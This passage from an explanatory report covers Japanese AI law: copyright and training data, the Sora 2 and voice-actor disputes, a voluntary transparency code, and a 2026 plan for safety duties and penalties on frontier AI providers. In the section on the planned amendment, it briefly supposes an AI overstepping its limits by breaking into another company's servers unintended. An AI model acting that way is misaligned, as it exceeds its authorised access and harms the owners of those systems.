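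These suits are more about using articles in answers than about training models. According to AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing, Article 30-4 does not cover using works as input to generate similar works. Article 47-5 may still help an AI search company, because it lets search and analysis services show a minor part of a work incidentally. The suits therefore depend largely on how closely the answers follow the articles and how much of the text they reproduce.

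In October 2026, Japanese book publishers asked a wholesaler to stop selling books to Anthropic (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Verleger fordern Buchgroßhändler zum Stopp der Verkäufe an Anthropic auf*). A subsidiary of the wholesaler Nippan had sold Japanese books to the American company between December 2024 and December 2025, and the sales came to light through a court case in the United States. Since Article 30-4 has no opt-out, publishers who object to training have a better chance of persuading a bookseller to stop sales than of invoking the article against the buyer.

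Business groups argue that creators also need the exception. In its comments on the draft guidance, 新経済連盟 (2024), the Japan Association of New Economy, argued that good AI requires a steady supply of good human work, and that Japan should make full use of Article 30-4 to build a cycle in which AI and human work support each other. It also thought that most developers already respected robots.txt. The electronics association JEITA welcomed guidance that kept the existing law, citing worldwide competition in generative AI, but wanted several points clarified.

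The exception does not require developers to pay creators, so the cycle depends on income from licences, sales to readers, or new work made with AI. In the 2018 reform, lawmakers classed non-enjoyment uses among acts that do not normally harm rights holders. That premise is harder to accept for a program whose output competes with the works it learned from than for one that detects plagiarism. Defenders answer that copyright law has always allowed competition without copying.

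### The dispute over Sora 2

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Users in the United States and Canada soon shared clips with recognisable characters from Japanese anime and games. OpenAI had initially expected rights holders to opt out if they did not want their characters used. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them finer control, closer to an opt-in system, and said the company would try sharing revenue with those who took part. OpenAI also blocked many requests for well-known characters.

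The Japanese government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI and intellectual property, announced the request on 10 October and called anime and manga irreplaceable treasures. IT之家's *日本法院首次确认声音受法律保护* (2026) says the government asked OpenAI not to train Sora 2 on anime and manga in ways that infringed copyright. Taira, by then digital minister, hoped OpenAI would comply voluntarily but raised the possibility of using the AI Promotion Act. Akihisa Shiozaki of the LDP wanted Japan to lead in writing rules.

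On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body representing Japanese studios and publishers, wrote to OpenAI. It demanded that the company stop training on its members' works without permission and respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora 2's output. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, and that a company cannot escape liability by letting owners object later. At the end of the month, major publishers joined the Japan Cartoonists Association and an animation industry body in a statement calling for prior consent to training and output, disclosure of training data, and payment.

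This dispute began with the videos themselves, so Article 30-4 could not settle it. A clip that reproduces a character's creative expression is subject to the ordinary infringement test even if the training was lawful. CODA also argued that copying during training might itself be infringement if the model produced such close likenesses. That argument follows the guidance's reasoning about mixed purposes. But under the guidance, even very frequent copies in a model's output are only evidence of purpose, and Japanese copyright law may not apply to training that took place abroad.

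OpenAI's changes met part of the demand about output. The demand for consent to all training asked for more than Japanese law gives.

### Voice actors and the Tsuda ruling

Voice actors have a different problem, because copyright does not protect a voice as such. It can protect a script, and performers have related rights in recordings of their performances, but an AI imitation might not copy either the script or a recording. In October 2024, 26 voice actors began campaigning against the unauthorised use of their voices by generative AI.

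Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda, known for *Yu-Gi-Oh!* and *Jujutsu Kaisen*, sued TikTok's operator over an anonymous account. From July 2024 to September 2025, the account holder posted at least 188 videos of ghost stories and conspiracy theories with an AI narrator that sounded like him, and earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month. The defence argued that the AI had learned from the voice of the account holder's friend, according to inews24's report of the ruling (2026).

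On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised for the first time that publicity rights can protect a voice. These rights let people control the commercial use of an identity that attracts customers. According to the pop culture site KAI-YOU, the judges reasoned that a voice, like a portrait, symbolises the person. They dismissed Tsuda's request to delete the videos because TikTok's operator had already removed them and the account.

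The ruling helps famous performers most, since an unknown actor may struggle to show that their voice attracts customers. In August, a Justice Ministry panel had also concluded that publicity rights cover voices and that AI developers and providers may share liability in some cases.

A non-profit that monitors publicity rights counted more than 40,000 social media posts using voices without permission, with 335 million views. It estimated the losses at 3 to 4.5 billion yen. The practice appears widespread, but the loss estimate depends on whether the posters would have bought licences, and at what price.

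### The code on training data

The government has responded to the demand for disclosure with a voluntary code. On 25 August 2026 it adopted the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, which covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, including foreign ones. The code does not change Article 30-4. Companies that accept it must follow each principle or explain why they don't, an approach borrowed from corporate governance.

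The code has three principles:

- Companies publish an outline of their models, training data and crawlers, and of their measures to protect intellectual property. These include respecting robots.txt and avoiding pirate sites.
- A rights holder who has begun or is preparing legal proceedings can ask whether the training data included particular web addresses.
- A user who notices that AI output resembles someone else's work can ask a similar question.

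Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets or security information. They only have to check records they can easily search, so their answers depend on how well they have kept those records.

A company that answers truthfully may help someone sue it, because proof that a model was trained on a work would support the presumption of reliance in court. This gives companies a reason to refuse to answer.

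The government consulted on a draft code from December 2025 to January 2026 and received 2,161 opinions, including submissions from 99 organisations. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, some respondents wanted a binding code, or legislation if companies ignored it. The internet providers' association JAIPA objected that describing a model's architecture would reveal technical secrets. The software industry group BSA later welcomed the revised text's narrower scope and its explicit statement that it was not binding. The December draft had cited the EU's AI law as a model, but the final code does not. The Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, called the code toothless and complained that the government had neglected rights protection.

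*生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed on the first day, 26 October. SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, agreed to answer questions about web addresses within limits it considers reasonable given the records it keeps. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, refused, saying it does not hold the addresses its training data came from.

Google published the general outline but declined to answer individual questions. It argued that its models do not store the original data or addresses, that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a particular address was used, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The first argument is irrelevant because the code covers what data was used for training, not what remains inside the model. The lack of a reliable search system is a more serious obstacle, but companies without one are asked under the code to say when it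 will be ready, and Google gave no date. The Cabinet Office does not review the explanations, so a rights holder who finds one inadequate cannot appeal to that office.

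## Why is Japan now planning duties and penalties for the most capable AI?

The Japanese government decided in 2026 that advice and guidance were not enough to control the risks of the most capable AI. Officials had become more worried about cyberattacks, terrorism and AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Some companies had also failed to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which relies on their goodwill. In November 2026 the government therefore outlined an amendment that would require providers of frontier AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents. Companies would face penalties for defying the government, but not simply for developing or offering AI.

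### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The government founded the Japan AISI in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. The institute evaluates models and writes guidance, but it is not a regulator. The AI Promotion Act does not require developers to submit models for testing or to fix those that do badly.

On 19 December 2025 a Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee called for a much stronger Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Britain's as the benchmark. Its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) set two urgent goals. Developers around the world should commission the Japan AISI to test their frontier models before release, and the institute should get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders would both use AI. The subcommittee accepted that the institute would at first need help from other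 public agencies and private organisations, but wanted it to build its own testing and research capacity over time and to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers.

Four days later the Cabinet promised the institute more staff in the first AI Basic Plan. A working group met three times in February and March 2026 to discuss strengthening the institute, according to the Cabinet Office. More staff will help, but the party's first goal also depends on foreign companies, which have little reason to commission tests from the institute unless it finds problems their own engineers missed. The November amendment would write a larger role for the institute into law.

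### Why the government found the 2025 law too weak

The government was already concerned about cyberattacks in June 2026, when it published a draft of the second AI Basic Plan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, citing Jiji Press, reported that the drafters had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. At that stage, the government proposed to respond by cooperating more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers.

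By October Japan was considering binding rules. The Cabinet Office set up a seven-member working group under Joji Shishido, the law professor who also leads the talks on AI liability. Its task was to consider what to do if a powerful model put lives in serious danger, either because people misused it or because it behaved unexpectedly. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister overseeing the work, told the group's first meeting on 28 October that a simple choice between tighter and looser regulation no longer fitted the problem. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the review on 9 November at a conference on AI security hosted by the French government.

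*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported from the minutes that members found several weaknesses in Article 16. One said that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some areas, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another noted that the article covers cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. A third pointed out that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing regulates the development and testing of a model.

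The working group's outline of 18 November added that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The expert panel behind the 2025 law had reserved legal regulation for matters where the state could not expect voluntary action. By that standard, this lack of cooperation is a reason to legislate.

But the working group did not say how many companies had refused, who they were, or what the government had asked them. The outline does not show that the government's early 2026 inquiry into Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was one of these cases. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the companies acted in bad faith or had reasonable objections, such as protecting trade secrets.

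### What the amendment would require

The working group discussed a first draft on 11 November and a fuller outline a week later. The government presented the outline of a bill on 27 November.

The group saw a strong need for new law only where an AI system above a certain level of capability posed one of a few specific risks. These are misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by the AI that causes serious disruption.

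The law would cover companies whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing such harm and whose service people in Japan use to a certain extent. It would cover foreign companies on the same terms as Japanese ones. The group would consider exempting specialised services whose design makes them low-risk. It was also reluctant to place the full duties on a business that only builds another company's model into its own product, since the model's supplier is better placed to make it safe.

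The outline of 18 November, as 日本時事新聞 summarised it, lists what the law should contain:

- Providers must take measures to protect the public from the risks of their AI.
- They must report serious harm, and the state can demand further reports.
- The state can recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them.
- Penalties apply to companies that breach a reporting duty or an order.
- The Japan AISI takes on a larger role.

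The safety measures would include making models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, according to a Kyodo report cited by IT之家. Providers would also have to prevent their AI from overstepping its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers without anyone intending it. Under the plan Kyodo described, people who only use AI would not face penalties.

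Suppose criminals attack a Japanese hospital using a chatbot from a foreign company with many users in Japan. The company would have to report the incident if the harm was serious enough. Officials could demand details of its safeguards and recommend improvements if they found them inadequate. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and they could seek a penalty if it disobeyed. A company that reported promptly and did what officials asked would face no penalty under this law, even if its carelessness had helped the attackers. The hospital would have to seek compensation under other laws.

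The working group calls these "indirect" penalties. In October, members had also raised the possibility of issuing emergency orders and punishing violations directly where public safety was at stake. Indirect penalties suit a field where experts still disagree about which safety measures are adequate, because an order specifies exactly what the company must do. But they also give a careless company a second chance, which is a serious drawback if the first incident is a catastrophe. An automated attack may also be over before officials have written a recommendation.

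### How severe would the penalties be?

The outline of 18 November set no maximum penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, reported that the bill would allow fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. He also reported on-site inspections, penalties for false reports, and the power to name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. Jiji Press covered the same day's announcement without giving a maximum, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

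The date of the bill is also uncertain. Jiji reported only that the government wanted to finish it early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal expects submission during the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Until the Diet passes a bill, the 2025 law remains unchanged.

The penalties may also be hard to enforce abroad. Japanese officials can inspect an office in Tokyo, but the staff and servers they need to examine may be in California. Members of the working group warned that if Japan could not enforce the rules against foreign companies, the burden would fall mainly on domestic ones. They also raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes without knowing who developed them. The duties apply to companies that provide a service, so they may not cover someone who runs such a model on their own computer.

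### What the amendment leaves alone

The working group said it was "not appropriate" to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting both. It also rejected a single law covering every kind of AI risk. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with most problems. New rules would apply only to dangers those laws could not handle.

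Employment, privacy and anti-discrimination law would therefore still govern an employer's biased recruitment system. The amendment would also do little for an illustrator who objects to AI training or a consumer whose shopping agent overspends. It addresses the complaint that the 2025 law had no penalties, but only for a small group of companies and a few extreme risks.

The group also wanted to limit the burden on the companies the law would cover. It proposed clear criteria so that companies could tell whether the law applied to them, protection for confidential information about their models, and rules compatible with those of other countries. It said companies should not have to report the same matter twice under different Japanese laws.

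### What the companies told the working group

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI are confidential. Those from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions differ on how early the state should intervene and which developers it should regulate, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

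Anthropic went furthest in supporting regulation. It said that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient and backed clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers. It suggested binding duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, so that companies would not have to repeat the work for each government. Reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme that Japan launched in 2023, could count towards the Japanese duty.

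Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. It said any required incident reports should mainly cover cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, and should fit existing procedures for reporting cyber incidents. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to all developers, regardless of their size, their nationality or whether their models were open-weight, while Anthropic wanted the rules to apply only to frontier developers.

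SB Intuitions was most concerned that Japanese companies would carry an unfair burden if the rules did not work equally well against services run from abroad. It also asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

The outline reflects much of what the companies agreed on, including international consistency and the protection of secrets. It gives Google less than it wanted on timing, because the state could ask for information when serious harm was likely as well as after it had occurred. Its list of duties does not include Anthropic's regular risk reports. All of these companies have a commercial interest in the result. A large developer that already writes safety reports for other governments can comply more cheaply than a new competitor, while a domestic developer gains if foreign rivals face the same costs. The companies'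 agreement on a point shows that it would be workable for them, but not that it would protect the public.

### The return of a proposal from 2024

Some in the LDP wanted binding rules for frontier AI before the AI Promotion Act. In February 2024, volunteers from the party's AI working group made the case for such rules in Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues' *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). They argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for frontier models. The Hiroshima AI Process had produced guidelines for developers and providers, but each country had to decide how to make companies follow them.

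The party adopted a version of this idea in its white paper that April. In May the government's AI strategy team wrote *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which treated developers of high-impact, high-risk AI as a separate policy category. The government left this distinction out of the 2025 Act.

Three of the working group's seven members, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the Hitotsubashi University professor Naoto Ikegai, helped write the February 2024 draft. Shiozaki, who oversees the group, also worked on the party's early AI proposals. The amendment is therefore partly a return to what the "AI-friendly" party had wanted from the start, and the group's conclusion is not fully independent support for the 2024 proposal. The other members include Keidanren's Miho Naganuma and ABEJA's chief executive, Yosuke Okada, so business was also represented.

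### How the plan compares with rules abroad

The EU and California both identify the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations. California's law starts at 10^26, ten times as many. Japan has not set a figure. One member of the working group objected that the computation needed to train such models would fall over time, and wanted to use tests of their abilities as well.

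| | Which AI is covered | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (planned) | Highly capable AI used to a certain extent in Japan; no figure set | Breaching a reporting duty or an order | 100 million yen and a year in prison, according to Faisal |
| EU | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk from 10^25 operations | Breaching the Act's duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros |
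| California | Frontier models from 10^26 operations | Breaching the law's duties | Civil penalty of $1 million |

A capability test is a better measure of danger than computation, but it is harder to apply. A company knows how much computation it has used but may not know in advance how an official will rate its model. According to Faisal, the Japan AISI would assess both models' capability and the adequacy of their safeguards, so the law would also depend on the expertise that the LDP wanted the institute to acquire in 2025.

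The EU can also impose much larger fines. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, several hundred times the maximum reported for Japan. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and it has had the power to fine their providers since August 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026. A large American developer that meets these requirements may have to do little more for Japan if the Japanese government accepts the same evidence.

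US federal policy has moved in the other direction. In their 2024 draft, Tonomura and his colleagues cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of the trend towards regulation, though they noted that it bound federal agencies and not companies directly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The working group used state laws for its American comparison in 2026.

### Did foreign analysts misjudge Japan?

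In February 2025, the think tank CSIS (2025) described Japan as slowing down in the race to regulate AI. It contrasted the expert panel's interim report with two Japanese reports from the first half of 2024 that had taken a very different view of regulation. After the Act passed, the law firm White & Case similarly described it in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* as promoting AI and regulating it lightly, with basic principles instead of the EU's detailed prohibitions.

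These were accurate descriptions of the 2025 law, and the November outline confirms part of the CSIS analysis, since Japan still leaves most AI risks to the laws and ministries responsible for each industry. But for frontier AI, the change of direction in early 2025 lasted less than two years. By August 2026, the law firm One Asia Lawyers was warning clients in *日本のAI法制* (2026) that the existing system was transitional, because the government had committed to constant review.

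Faisal writes that the amendment would end Japan's status as the most permissive major economy on AI regulation. He offers no systematic comparison to support that ranking, and the amendment would leave most Japanese companies that develop or use AI under the same light rules.
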